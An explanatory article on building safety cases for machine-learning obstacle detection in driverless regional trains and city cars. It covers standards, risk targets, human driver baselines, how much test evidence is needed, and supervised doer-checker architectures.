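# Shared problems in safety cases for machine learning in driverless trains and city cars

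## Machine learning in trains and cars, and what a safety case must show

In a driverless vehicle, an automatic system does the driver's work, and a large part of that work is watching the way ahead. A closed metro line needs little watching because walls, fences and platform doors keep people off the track. On an ordinary railway or a city street, however, people, animals, fallen trees and other vehicles can be in the path. Developers of driverless trains for ordinary railways and driverless cars for cities both rely on machine learning to detect these obstacles. Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions.

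Anyone who wants to run a driverless train or car needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Railway engineers and car engineers have separate standards for making that argument. In February 2024, a working group at Schloss Dagstuhl, a meeting centre for computer scientists in Germany, compared the two fields and identified four shared problems. Deshmukh, Könighofer and colleagues published the list in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Mobility*. To understand these problems, readers need to know what machine learning does in the vehicle and how engineers usually show that software is safe.

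### What a perception component does

A perception component is the trained model, or group of models, that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. On a regional train approaching a rural level crossing, for example, cameras deliver images several times a second, and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, delivers a cloud of points. One model identifies the rails the train will run on, because a person beside the neighbouring track may be in no danger. Another looks for objects in or near the space the train will pass through, estimates their distance and classifies each one, for example as a person, cow or plastic bag. The obstacle detection function is the whole chain, including the sensors, the perception components and any voters (parts that compare several results and choose one). It reports whether something is in the train's path, and the train brakes or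 continues accordingly.

*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists typical safety goals for an autonomous train's perception system. The system should recognise dangerous objects in the clearance envelope, the space the train needs free. It should also recognise people who enter that envelope or the strip beside it, where the suction of a passing train can catch them. And it should avoid unjustified emergency braking, which can throw standing passengers off their feet. The system should therefore limit both misses, where it fails to report a danger that is present, and false alarms, where it reports a danger that is not there. Making the system more sensitive usually reduces misses but adds false alarms.

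A city car's perception system has to report more than a train's, though at shorter range, including dozens of road users at once, traffic lights, lane markings and perhaps a police officer's hand signals. It also has to predict what people will do next, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the perception group at the Dagstuhl seminar separated uncertainty about an object's state (such as its position and speed) from uncertainty about its class and about whether it exists at all. For a train looking a kilometre ahead, an object's existence is often the hardest of the three to establish.

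Engineers write explicit rules for some railway functions. "If the speed exceeds the limit, apply the brake" is a complete rule, and a programmer can implement it in a few lines. Nobody has managed to write a rule that identifies a person from pixel values, because the person may be crouching, half hidden by a signal post, or wearing a grey coat against grey ballast. Developers therefore collect images, label the people in them, and let an algorithm adjust the model's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that set how strongly each input counts, until the output matches the labels. The labelled images replace a written specification, and Thomas and Conrad warn that a task defined implicitly can be ambiguous, biased or incomplete.

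The railway group at Dagstuhl concluded that engineers don't need a deep neural network for a task they can specify fully. Conventional software assurance starts from a complete written requirement, which is missing for the tasks where machine learning is used. Better tools may narrow this gap, but immature tools are not its only cause.

### Stopping distance and sight

The physical task differs a good deal between rail and road. A vehicle at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. The figures below are illustrative and assume level ground and full braking from the first instant.

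| | Regional train | City car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) | 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) |
| Braking rate | 0.8 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Braking distance | about 1.2 km | about 14 m |
| Braking time | about 56 s | about 2 s |
| Extra distance for each second of delay | 44 m | 14 m |
| Width in the image of a person 0.5 m wide | about 2 pixels at 1 km | about 95 pixels at 20 m |

The last row assumes the same camera in both vehicles, with 2,000 pixels across a 30-degree field of view. Each pixel then covers 0.015 degrees, or 26 cm at 1 km, so a person half a metre wide fills just under two pixels. A lens with a 5-degree view would raise that to about 11 pixels, but it would show a strip only 87 m wide at 1 km and less than 2 m wide at 20 m, and on a curve the track would soon move out of view. A train therefore needs several cameras or another long-range sensor. The railway group at Dagstuhl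 mentioned telescope cameras.

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025) reports a small practical test of signal detection. British practice is for a signal to be visible for 4 to 8 seconds before the train passes it, which at 125 mph means 220 to 440 m. The researchers photographed green lineside signals from 400 m with a 2K camera and ran a common object detector on the images, using OSDaR23, a public set of labelled railway recordings. The detector produced no valid detection. The test, which the paper calls minimal, is weak evidence about what purpose-built sensors could do, since it used one detector and a dataset with a different emphasis. The paper's explanation for the result is that at 200 to 400 m a small target occupies a handful of pixels and the background swamps it.

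Suppose somebody steps onto the track 500 m ahead of the train in the table. Even with instant detection, the train would still be travelling at about 123 km/h when it reached them. No perception component can prevent that collision at such speeds, so a safety case must show which collisions the function can prevent. Partly for this reason, railways rely more on sensors in the infrastructure than on sensors aboard the train, as the perception group at Dagstuhl observed. Unlike a train, a city car can steer around obstacles, and it can usually just stop, although the seminar's automotive group thought stopping was an insufficient safety measure on freeways.

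Train drivers make up for seeing only a short distance ahead by knowing the route. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people recruited through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union. Two, both union safety staff, said that a car driver reacts to signals as they come, whereas a train driver has to know the signal locations, level crossings and station entry speeds kilometres beforehand. To learn a new route, a driver spends weeks or months riding in the cab and takes an exam. This training is documented, though a union has an interest in stressing how hard the job is.

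A driverless train can get this knowledge from a map, and the fixed layout of a railway is an advantage over the road. H and colleagues argue that safety analysis can therefore go route by route, since little changes along a line apart from weather, lighting and incidental obstacles. However, an obstacle detection function is there to find those incidental obstacles.

### Levels of automation and where driverless vehicles run

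Rail and road engineers grade automation on different scales. The rail scale, the grade of automation (GoA), is based on which staff remain on the train and what they do. The road scale, from the engineering society SAE International, runs from level 0 to level 5 and is based on who performs the driving task. There is no official conversion, but the two scales can be compared by who watches the track or road ahead.

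| Who watches the way ahead | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at all times | GoA 1: a driver drives while a protection system supervises. GoA 2: the train starts and stops automatically, with a driver in the cab | Levels 0 to 2: the car may steer and brake, but the driver supervises |
| The system, with a person ready to take over on request | No counterpart | Level 3 |
| The system alone, under stated conditions | GoA 3: no driver, staff on board. GoA 4: no staff | Level 4 |
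| The system alone, everywhere | No counterpart | Level 5 |

For perception in rail, the important step is from GoA 2 to GoA 3. A GoA 3 regional train needs much the same perception capability as a level 4 city car.

The "stated conditions" in the table are the operational design domain (ODD), which is the place, weather, light, traffic and speed in which the system is meant to operate. An ODD might be "the branch line from A to B, up to 160 km/h, by day, with visibility above 2 km". The ODD limits what the safety case has to prove, but the operator must notice when conditions fall outside it. Hunter and colleagues prefer to start from an operational domain model, a list of the hazards that any system will meet in a given place. Their reason is that an ODD describes what one product can handle, while railways assemble trains from many existing designs.

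Driverless metros at GoA 4 have spread where the infrastructure is closed and controlled. Open main lines have proved much harder, which H and colleagues attribute largely to perception and assurance. In the best-known exception, the mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains on its own remote network in Western Australia since the end of the 2010s. In Europe, work on open lines is still at the project stage: safe.trAIn in Germany, for driverless regional trains, and several projects in France, some on existing lines and some on quiet regional ones. Road vehicles are further along. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver in American cities including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Baidu has done so in Wuhan and elsewhere in China.

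### A small safety case

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a system counts as safe when its risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, is below the level that society tolerates. Engineers translate this requirement into a safety integrity level (SIL) for each function, from 1 (least strict) to 4 (strictest). Carmakers use a related scale, ASIL A to D.

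The safety case links such demands to evidence. It often has three layers, shown here with invented figures for the train in the table above.

- **Claim.** On the line from A to B, by day, the train stops before it reaches a person who is already standing on the track when the train is 1,500 m away.
- **Argument.** The train needs at most 1,240 m to stop. The obstacle detection function reports the person within 5 seconds, during which the train covers about 220 m. The sum is 1,460 m, which is less than 1,500 m.
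- **Evidence.** Records of brake trials; results of 2,000 test approaches to a dummy on the track; an audit which found that the test approaches match the conditions on the line.

The detection claim in this argument is weaker than the braking claim, so an assessor looking for flaws will spend more time on it. Braking follows well-understood physics, and a result at 150 km/h is good evidence of what will happen at 160 km/h. Two thousand approaches to a dummy show how the function responds to similar dummies, but applying those results to a child sitting between the rails requires an inference from tests to service that somebody has to defend. With ordinary software, the assessor could support that inference by following the program from requirement to code, but this is mostly impossible with a trained model.

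### Why conventional software assurance does not carry over

Railway software in Europe follows EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*, 2023), a standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. Developers break system requirements down into software requirements, then an architecture, then components that programmers write, and they check each step against the one before. Konstantin Dmitriev and two colleagues, writing about aircraft in 2021, identified where machine learning breaks this chain, and Thomas and Conrad apply their analysis to trains.

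Traceability is the first thing lost when a neural network replaces conventional code. In conventional code, an engineer can point to the lines that implement a given requirement and identify which requirement any line serves. A neural network has no line for "recognise people in dark clothing". Any ability to do so is spread across weights that are also involved in everything else the network does, and in practice nobody can trace a particular weight to a particular requirement.

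As a result, test coverage provides weaker evidence. Standards usually require two kinds. Requirements coverage measures how much of the required behaviour the tests exercise, and developers can't demonstrate it where the requirements exist only implicitly, in the model. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests execute. It is meant to reveal code that no requirement calls for, or gaps in the tests. If a program contains the instruction "if an object is nearer than 1,200 m, brake; otherwise continue", each branch needs its own test, and a branch that no test reaches is a sign of one of these problems. A neural network has hardly any branches. Whatever the image shows, its code multiplies numbers, adds them up, applies a simple function and moves on to the next layer. A test with a single random image can execute nearly all of this code, so a developer could report almost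 complete coverage while knowing very little about how the network behaves. Researchers have proposed substitutes that measure activity inside the network, but Thomas and Conrad find none that is generally accepted.

That leaves verification, which conventionally includes having people review the requirements and code for accuracy and consistency. Reading a model's weights reveals very little, but tests on a separate set of data can replace some of this review, so Thomas and Conrad call the verification objectives partially achievable. They think the other gaps can be partly closed by splitting the ODD into many small, precisely described pieces and checking that the training data represent each piece and that the model performs well in it. Developers can then trace and test each piece as a requirement. Structural coverage remains unsolved. They estimate that, with such measures, a single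 machine learning component might reach "basic integrity", the level below SIL 1, or perhaps a first level of safety integrity. This is their judgement, and they do not work through an example. Any higher level has to come from the architecture around the component.

CENELEC's table of techniques for software architecture marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against them at basic integrity. Developers can still use a technique marked "not recommended", but they have to write down their reasons in the quality assurance plan, and the assessor may accept them. Developers who keep to one of the approved combinations of techniques can count on acceptance if the work is sound, while those who rely on machine learning must make the whole case for it themselves. Thierry Lecomte of Clearsy, a French company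 that builds safety-critical railway systems, told the Dagstuhl seminar that the main objection is that it is hard to explain what the model does.

### The main standards and their status

For railways, EN 50126 covers the process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety throughout a system's life. LDRA's *RAMS standards*, a software tool vendor's guide, describes it as the top-level standard in the family. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling, and a new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), replaced the 2018 text in May 2026. EN 50716 covers software and supersedes EN 50128 and EN 50657. Slovakia, for example, withdraws the two older standards on 30 October 2026, according to the notice in its national edition of CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023).

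For road vehicles, ISO 26262 (2018) covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from systems that work as designed but meet a situation they can't handle or are misused in a foreseeable way. It applies, for example, when a neural network overlooks a pedestrian even though neither the network nor its hardware is faulty. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to insufficient outputs and errors of AI elements, but it is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full standard. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case itself for products that run without human supervision, and leaves the design to the manufacturer. Separate cybersecurity standards cover attacks.

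New rail work on machine learning is modest so far. CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to EN 50716, went out for comment in April 2026, with a deadline of 26 June and publication forecast for April 2027. It adds no technical requirements, as the project page for the German version, DIN's *Railway Applications*, confirms. Most of it concerns AI tools that help people develop software, and it clarifies that the table with the "not recommended" mark applies to functions that run in service and not directly to such tools. The draft keeps the mark but drops a sentence from 2023 which said that only industries without rigorous software verification were building machine learning into their products and processes.

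A British committee covers rail standards on cybersecurity, AI and machine learning, but its only current project, according to BSI's *Railway Electrotechnical Applications*, is about cybersecurity. The International Union of Railways began a three-year project on AI in rail operations in 2025, as UIC's *Artificial Intelligence in Rail* (2025) reports. RSSB's *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents British research on how rail staff and AI systems work together. None of this work provides a recognised method for approving a perception component.

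### The four problems that rail and road share

The railway group at Dagstuhl had six members, from universities, Siemens and Clearsy. Deshmukh and colleagues list four challenges that the group saw as shared with urban driving: "the positive contribution of ML in safety arguments", "the introduction of security attacks", "the offering of guarantees to cover sufficiently the environmental conditions", and "the ability to explain why ML fails by generalizing a single prediction error". They give each challenge only one sentence, so any fuller account, including the one that follows, is an interpretation, and the group may have meant something narrower.

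One discussion among six people is weak evidence that these four challenges are the right ones. But they overlap a good deal with four "hard" challenges that CENELEC had published a few months earlier in an annex to EN 50716: complete and accurate training data, verification of the trained software, validation that it has learned the correct function, and adversarial attacks together with missing causality. CENELEC calls these challenges "hard" because nobody can yet be confident of solving them with either existing techniques or those under development.

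CENELEC's annex has nothing that corresponds to a model's positive contribution to safety. Engineers mostly treat a trained model as a liability and surround it with conventional parts that keep the vehicle safe if the model is wrong. The safety case then relies on those parts and includes no credit for the model. This approach is of limited use for a driverless train on open track, because no conventional part can recognise a person a kilometre away. If the train stops because of the model, the safety case must show how much safety the model adds and with what confidence.

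Security attacks appear on both lists. CENELEC gives the example of an image altered slightly so that the model assigns an object to a completely different category. It attributes this weakness to the model learning statistical correlations rather than causes. Attacks also complicate a safety case because attackers choose conditions deliberately, while failure rates from testing describe what happens when conditions vary by chance.

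The two lists are most alike on environmental conditions. CENELEC wants the training data to include enough cases that a situation missing from them is sufficiently unlikely to occur in service. It does not specify how to count situations or how unlikely is sufficient. The Dagstuhl group added that railways have to use synthetic data for rare events such as mud on the track, whereas data for cars are relatively easy to obtain. That contrast is probably too strong. Ordinary traffic is easy to record, but the seminar's own automotive group named extracting special cases from data as one of its difficulties.

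The wording about a single prediction error is the hardest to interpret. The group probably had in mind an engineer who has found one error and wants to know what kind it is, though the wording could also mean that models fail because they generalise badly. When conventional software fails, the engineer can often find the faulty line, and the repair then holds for every input that passes through it. When a model misses a person, the miss may be a fluke, or it may belong to a failure class, a describable set of situations in which the model fails much more often than elsewhere, such as when people wear grey coats or are lit from behind. The engineer cannot tell which from the single image, and whether the trains can run the next morning depends on the answer.

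## Setting the required safety level and the amount of evidence

Somebody has to set how often the obstacle detection function may fail before testing starts, because that number determines whether one miss is too many. On European railways, the company that wants to make a change proposes the number and an independent assessor checks the reasoning. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, known as the common safety method, gives the company three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. It can apply an accepted code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in service, or estimate the risk explicitly. The company may combine these methods, and the assessor is not allowed to insist on a particular one.

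The safety target has to refer to what the train does, because authorities approve whole vehicles and never a machine learning component alone. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French railway safety authority, explains this from the authority's viewpoint. In its example, a component classifies what lies ahead as no obstacle, person, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for anything solid but speeds up for smoke, presumably to get clear of a fire. Mistaking a person for a cow therefore makes no difference, while mistaking a person for smoke is worse than not detecting the person. A single accuracy figure for the model would not distinguish these errors, so the target has to specify which ones matter.

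### Three legal routes

A code of practice saves the most work, because if a widely recognised code covers a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and the company need not analyse it further. Thomas and Conrad find no such code for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. The company may offer a less established code, but must then justify it to the assessor, which involves most of the work it hoped to avoid. Existing railway rules may still cover parts of the task. Braband, Kinas and colleagues included codes of practice in their approach for ATO-RISK, a German project on acceptable risk in automated rail (*SRSS 2023 Tagungsband*, the proceedings of a German signalling symposium).

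Explicit risk estimation is the usual route for anything new. The company estimates how often a hazard will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets two design targets for failures of technical functions. A failure that can lead directly to a catastrophic accident, with multiple deaths, must be "highly improbable", defined as at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. One that can lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, must be "improbable", defined as at most 10⁻⁷ failures per operating hour.

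These targets fit a perception component badly. A failure leads "directly" to an accident if no additional failure has to occur, but a missed detection harms nobody unless something is on the track, and the wording doesn't settle whether a trespasser counts as an additional failure. The company may also use a weaker target where it can show that barriers, such as fences, achieve the same safety. Besides meeting the target, the company must control systematic faults through processes laid down in commonly acknowledged standards. A model's misses are largely systematic, since the same weights and the same image produce the same miss every time, so explicit estimation is hampered by the same lack of standards as the code of practice.

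The remaining option is comparison with a reference system. That system must be proven in use, still qualify for approval, have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. Driverless metros don't meet these criteria because they run in a protected environment. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) argues that Rio Tinto's ore trains are no better as a model, because they cross desert and don't need obstacle detection.

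The remaining candidate for comparison is the train driver. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that the law allows this because the rules require similar, not identical, functions and interfaces. Engineers could compare the driver and the machine one function at a time. Specialists already accept a colour camera as similar to the human eye. A lidar has no human counterpart, so a company that uses one has to show in another way that its system is at least as safe. Tagiew and Balaji work at a research centre attached to the German Federal Railway Authority, but their paper is not an official position. Their reading is plausible, and if authorities accept it, the required safety level depends on how well drivers perform.

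### How well train drivers perform

Railway standards express human performance as a human error probability, the share of attempts at a task that go wrong. Thomas and Conrad report that simple approaches assume 10⁻³ errors per hour, which would set a demanding target for a perception system. They doubt this is the right baseline. The unit is also a problem, because errors per hour and errors per obstacle are different quantities.

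There have been few measurements of how train drivers react to obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji describe 711, recorded from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The German Aerospace Center tested 25 of the drivers and the Technical University of Berlin tested 18. As the simulated train ran along straight track at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, a cube appeared about 800 m ahead, and the driver sounded the horn on seeing it. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm wide and either dull brown or the orange of German railway safety jackets. The researchers also varied the train protection system, from driving by sight to continuous supervision, and recorded the reaction time, the remaining distance and the time to arrival.

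The paper presents the dataset but doesn't derive a benchmark from it. It shows the distribution of reaction times in each of 35 combinations of conditions, with 15 to 25 decisions each, but gives no average reaction time. It also finds that analysts can't assume the logarithms of these times follow a normal distribution. More seriously for a safety target, neither the project report nor the cleaned data include the number of cubes that drivers missed altogether. A complete set would have 756 decisions, so 45 are absent. These can't all be counted as misses, because in one group of runs at the Aerospace Center, all eight types of cube have exactly 23 records from 25 drivers, which suggests that two runs were lost. The raw data are public, so somebody could count the actual misses.

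Even a good count would overstate how well drivers perform in service, because these drivers knew that cubes were coming and a new one appeared every few minutes. A driver in service may go months without meeting an obstacle.

Tagiew and Balaji collected earlier field studies that measured how far away people notice things on the track. In one German experiment, observers noticed a person at 240 m, a person in a safety jacket at 400 m, and either at less than 60 m at night. A Russian experiment gave an average of 323 m for an adult-sized target and 186 m for a child-sized one. If the driver of the regional train described earlier sees a person at 240 m and brakes at once from 160 km/h, the train is still travelling at about 144 km/h when it reaches them. To stop within 240 m, it would have to be travelling at no more than about 70 km/h when the driver brakes.

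Lahneche and colleagues used accident records to address the question. A European operator gave them a list of 921 accidents in one region from January 2022 to January 2024, of which 611 had usable locations. Most obstacles that drivers avoid go unrecorded, so to estimate how many there were, the researchers assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or on a curve. Under that assumption, every obstacle met in those conditions becomes a recorded accident, and the accident rate there equals the obstacle rate. If obstacles are equally common in good visibility, any lower accident rate on straight track by day must be due to drivers stopping in time.

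Straight track by day made up 41.55% of train running but only 33.72% of accidents. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) ÷ (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 28%,

with an interval from 16% to 40%. Across all conditions the share falls to about 12%, because the method assumes that drivers avoid nothing at night or on curves.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. A driver can stop a slow train on a gentle curve, and the horn can clear people off the track even when the train can't stop. Both would make the true share higher than 28%. The study's own data also suggest a higher share. If drivers were equally helpless in all the bad conditions, accidents per unit of running would be the same in each, but the rate is about 17% higher on curves at night than on curves by day. Assuming that drivers are helpless only on curves at night raises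 the estimate for good visibility to about 35%. But wild animals are among the most common obstacles, and if they are on the track more often at night, the method credits drivers with a difference that the animals' habits caused. Four of the six authors worked at Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and benefits from a low human baseline. These concerns don't make 28% a bad estimate, but it is a single estimate from one region.

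The drivers' 88% collision rate also includes obstacles they saw but could not avoid, since many come into view too late for any train to stop. A company that compared its function's miss rate with this collision rate would get a very lenient target. A fair comparison would test the function and the drivers on the same train, with the same brakes and obstacles, and count collisions and impact speeds for each. Impact speed matters because late braking still reduces the harm, as Lahneche and colleagues point out.

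### Three rail targets and the conversion between them

There is no settled method for setting a target, and analysts have arrived at targets that look far apart. Mario Gleirscher and colleagues use 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour in their design for a driverless freight train. This is the least strict rate in SIL 3, which covers rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. Each lower level is ten times less strict. The rate equals the Commission's target for critical accidents, a reasonable class for a train without passengers. Braband and colleagues estimated severity and frequency for individual driving functions. Thomas and Conrad report that this led to levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The safe.trAIn project extended that work and settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand, but Thomas and Conrad do not show how this figure was derived.

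A rate per hour and a probability per obstacle can describe the same function. The missing quantity is how often an obstacle appears:

hazard rate = obstacles per hour × probability of a miss.

Suppose a train meets a dangerous obstacle once every 10,000 operating hours. If the detection function misses 1% of these obstacles, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour. To reduce the rate to 10⁻⁷ per hour, the function must miss no more than 0.1%.

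| One obstacle every | Hazard rate with 1% misses | Misses allowed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.01% |
| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 0.1% |
| 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1% |

The freight target and the safe.trAIn target differ by a factor of 100 in the first row and agree in the last. Much of the disagreement about safety levels could therefore come from different assumptions about how often something is on the track.

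That frequency is poorly known. Lahneche and colleagues report about 700 train trips a day in their region and assume 1.5 hours for each, which gives about 800,000 hours over the period. With 921 accidents, that is about one every 900 hours, close to the first row of the table. But their list includes animals, fallen trees and thrown stones, and only some of these events threaten a life. The rate for people and road vehicles must be lower, and it will vary between a fenced line and one with many level crossings. Under the common safety method, minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. Here any error in the estimated frequency changes the permitted miss rate by the same factor, so a tenfold error changes it tenfold.

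By the same arithmetic, "as good as a driver" in a safety case could mean very different rates, depending on the human baseline. If the error figure of 10⁻³ means one overlooked obstacle in a thousand, a driver who meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours overlooks 10⁻⁷ obstacles per hour, which is the freight target. If the baseline is instead the 88% of obstacles that trains hit, the rate is nearly 10⁻⁴ per hour.

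The function needs a target for false alarms as well as for misses. At ten images per second, a train processes 360 million images in the 10,000 hours between two obstacles. For false emergency stops to be no more common than justified ones, the function may brake wrongly only once in those 360 million images. Checking several images in a row before braking makes this target much easier to meet, but it delays braking.

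### Targets for driverless cars

Road engineers have no equivalent of the three legal routes, but they too compare the machine with a human driver. "Positive risk balance" means that automated cars should, on the whole, cause less harm than human drivers. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government made this a condition for approving automated cars. The baseline is average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or reading their phones.

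The "competent and careful human driver" is a stricter standard than a positive risk balance, because it excludes careless or incompetent drivers and applies to each situation separately. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths over some distance and automated cars cause 60, 20 of which any attentive driver would have prevented. The cars have a positive risk balance because they cause fewer deaths overall, but they fail the stricter test because of those 20 deaths. Under that test, a manufacturer can't offset a new kind of fatal error with lives saved elsewhere, as it can with a positive risk balance.

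UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), on automated lane keeping, defines this driver numerically. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 50 km/h, the car travels 16 m before the brakes act. The automated system must avoid any such collision that the model driver would have avoided. The simulator data on train drivers could supply the same kind of model for rail, although reaction time matters less when the train needs a kilometre to stop.

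A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems also uses a careful driver as its benchmark. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it for a final vote planned for that June. The draft requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service, and report problems. The required safety level thus depends on an argument that an authority accepts, rather than on one prescribed failure rate. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but only as an indication. The railway figure is the same number but measures the rate of dangerous failures rather than deaths.

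### The number of tests without a failure

Suppose the target is a miss rate of at most 1%. How many obstacles must the function detect, without a single miss, before anyone can claim this? If the true miss rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a function that only just fails the target would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. For small *p* the solution is close to

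*n* ≈ 3 / *p*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Read the other way round, *n* encounters without a miss give an upper limit of 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The same reasoning works for hours of operation and for miles.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| At most 1% misses | about 300 encounters |
| At most 0.1% misses | about 3,000 encounters |
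| At most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, shown directly | 30 million hours |
| No more deaths per mile than US drivers cause | 275 million miles |

The earlier example safety case used 2,000 test approaches to a dummy. If the function detected the dummy every time, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.15%, which is enough for a 1% target but not for a 0.1% target. If the 43 drivers in the simulators had noticed every cube, their 711 decisions could show only that their miss rate was below 0.4%.

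Running trains for 30 million hours before approval is impractical, since 100 trains running 20 hours a day would need 41 years. Restating the target as a miss rate doesn't shorten this by itself, because a train that meets one obstacle every 10,000 hours still needs 30 million hours to meet 3,000 of them. Testing takes less time only if the encounters are staged with dummies, recorded images or simulation, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the staged encounters resemble real ones.

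The last row of the table is the best-known estimate for cars, from *Driving to Safety* (2016) by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years, a total of 11 million hours of driving, which is the same order of magnitude as the railway figure. Injuries are much more frequent, so the same claim about injuries needs only about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety before launch through test driving alone and need other kinds of evidence as well. A large robotaxi fleet can reach such distances within a few years, but by then the cars are already carrying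 passengers.

A function must be much better than its target to be likely to pass a test that allows no misses. If the required miss rate is 1% and the function's true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Testers can plan to allow one miss, but then they need about 470 encounters. Designers can also combine several channels so that no single model has to reach 0.1%.

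### What breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, that they are drawn from the conditions in service, and that the function tested is the one that will run, but any of these assumptions can be false.

Dependent samples are the most common problem. A camera that films one person for ten seconds records a hundred images, but if the model misses the person in the first image because of a grey coat, it will probably miss them in the rest. Results from separate approaches can also be correlated. Suppose testers collect 300 approaches by using 30 dummies ten times each, and the correlation between results for the same dummy is 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 300 approaches are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent ones. The upper limit on the miss rate then rises from 1% to more than 5%. Testers can't estimate the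 correlation from a run with no misses, so they have to justify the value they assume from the test design.

Retraining can alter every weight in the network, so strictly speaking the count of test encounters then starts again from zero. In practice, developers find a miss, retrain and repeat the test. If the true miss rate stays at 1%, the function has a 5% chance of passing each new set of 300 encounters, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Reusing the old test set is worse, because the developers have already fitted the model to it. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of attempts as well as the final result.

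Even when the model is frozen, the equipment and surroundings it depends on can change. Boucault and colleagues mention ageing sensors, a different tint in the windscreen in front of the camera, and new housings for signal lights. They therefore want monitoring throughout service, and they list the volume of testing needed for statistical significance among the open questions.

Unrepresentative routes are the most serious problem, because more tests of the same kind don't help. Suppose that 5% of the people a train meets in service are in a situation that the tests never included, such as children crouching at dusk, and that the function misses 30% of them. Those misses alone bring the overall miss rate to 1.5%, above the 1% target. The function could still pass 300, 3,000 or 30,000 test approaches to standing adults in daylight without a miss.

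## Arguing that a machine learning component makes the system safer

Most safety cases treat the model purely as a hazard that other parts of the vehicle must contain. A company that carries out all of these tests can't use the results to strengthen such a safety case, because the argument would be the same whether the model missed 1% of obstacles or half of them.

Credit is the reduction in the claimed failure rate attributed to a component. Without credit, the assessor has to assume that the obstacle detection function misses every obstacle. If a train meets an obstacle every 10,000 hours, credit for a 1% miss rate lowers the claimed hazard rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, although the train behaves the same way in both cases.

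To earn safety credit for the model, the company has to show that the risk is lower with the model than without it. It also has to specify the alternative, which could be the same train with a driver or with a simpler detector. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a similar test for the whole system: it should perform at least as well as a human or a system without machine learning. The comparison has to include any harm that the model adds, such as injuries from needless emergency braking.

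### Three roles for a model

What the company must prove about the model depends on what happens when the model is wrong.

| Role of the model | If the model misses a person | Claim the safety case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised by conventional software | The conventional software stops the vehicle | The supervising software catches every dangerous output |
| One of several channels | Another channel may still report the person | The model's miss rate, and how often it fails together with the other channels |
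| The only means of performing the function | The vehicle does not brake | The model's miss rate meets the whole target throughout the ODD |

Engineers call the supervised arrangement a doer-checker architecture. In a car, the doer might be a model that proposes a path through a junction. The checker is a small conventional program that tests the proposal against fixed rules, such as a requirement that the car can always stop within the free space ahead. If the proposal breaks a rule, the checker rejects it and starts a fallback, such as braking in lane. In a related design called Simplex, control passes from a capable but unproven controller to a simple, verified one. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the planning group at the Dagstuhl seminar favoured this approach and wanted to use even black-box models, but inside a "safety net" of filters and rulebooks.

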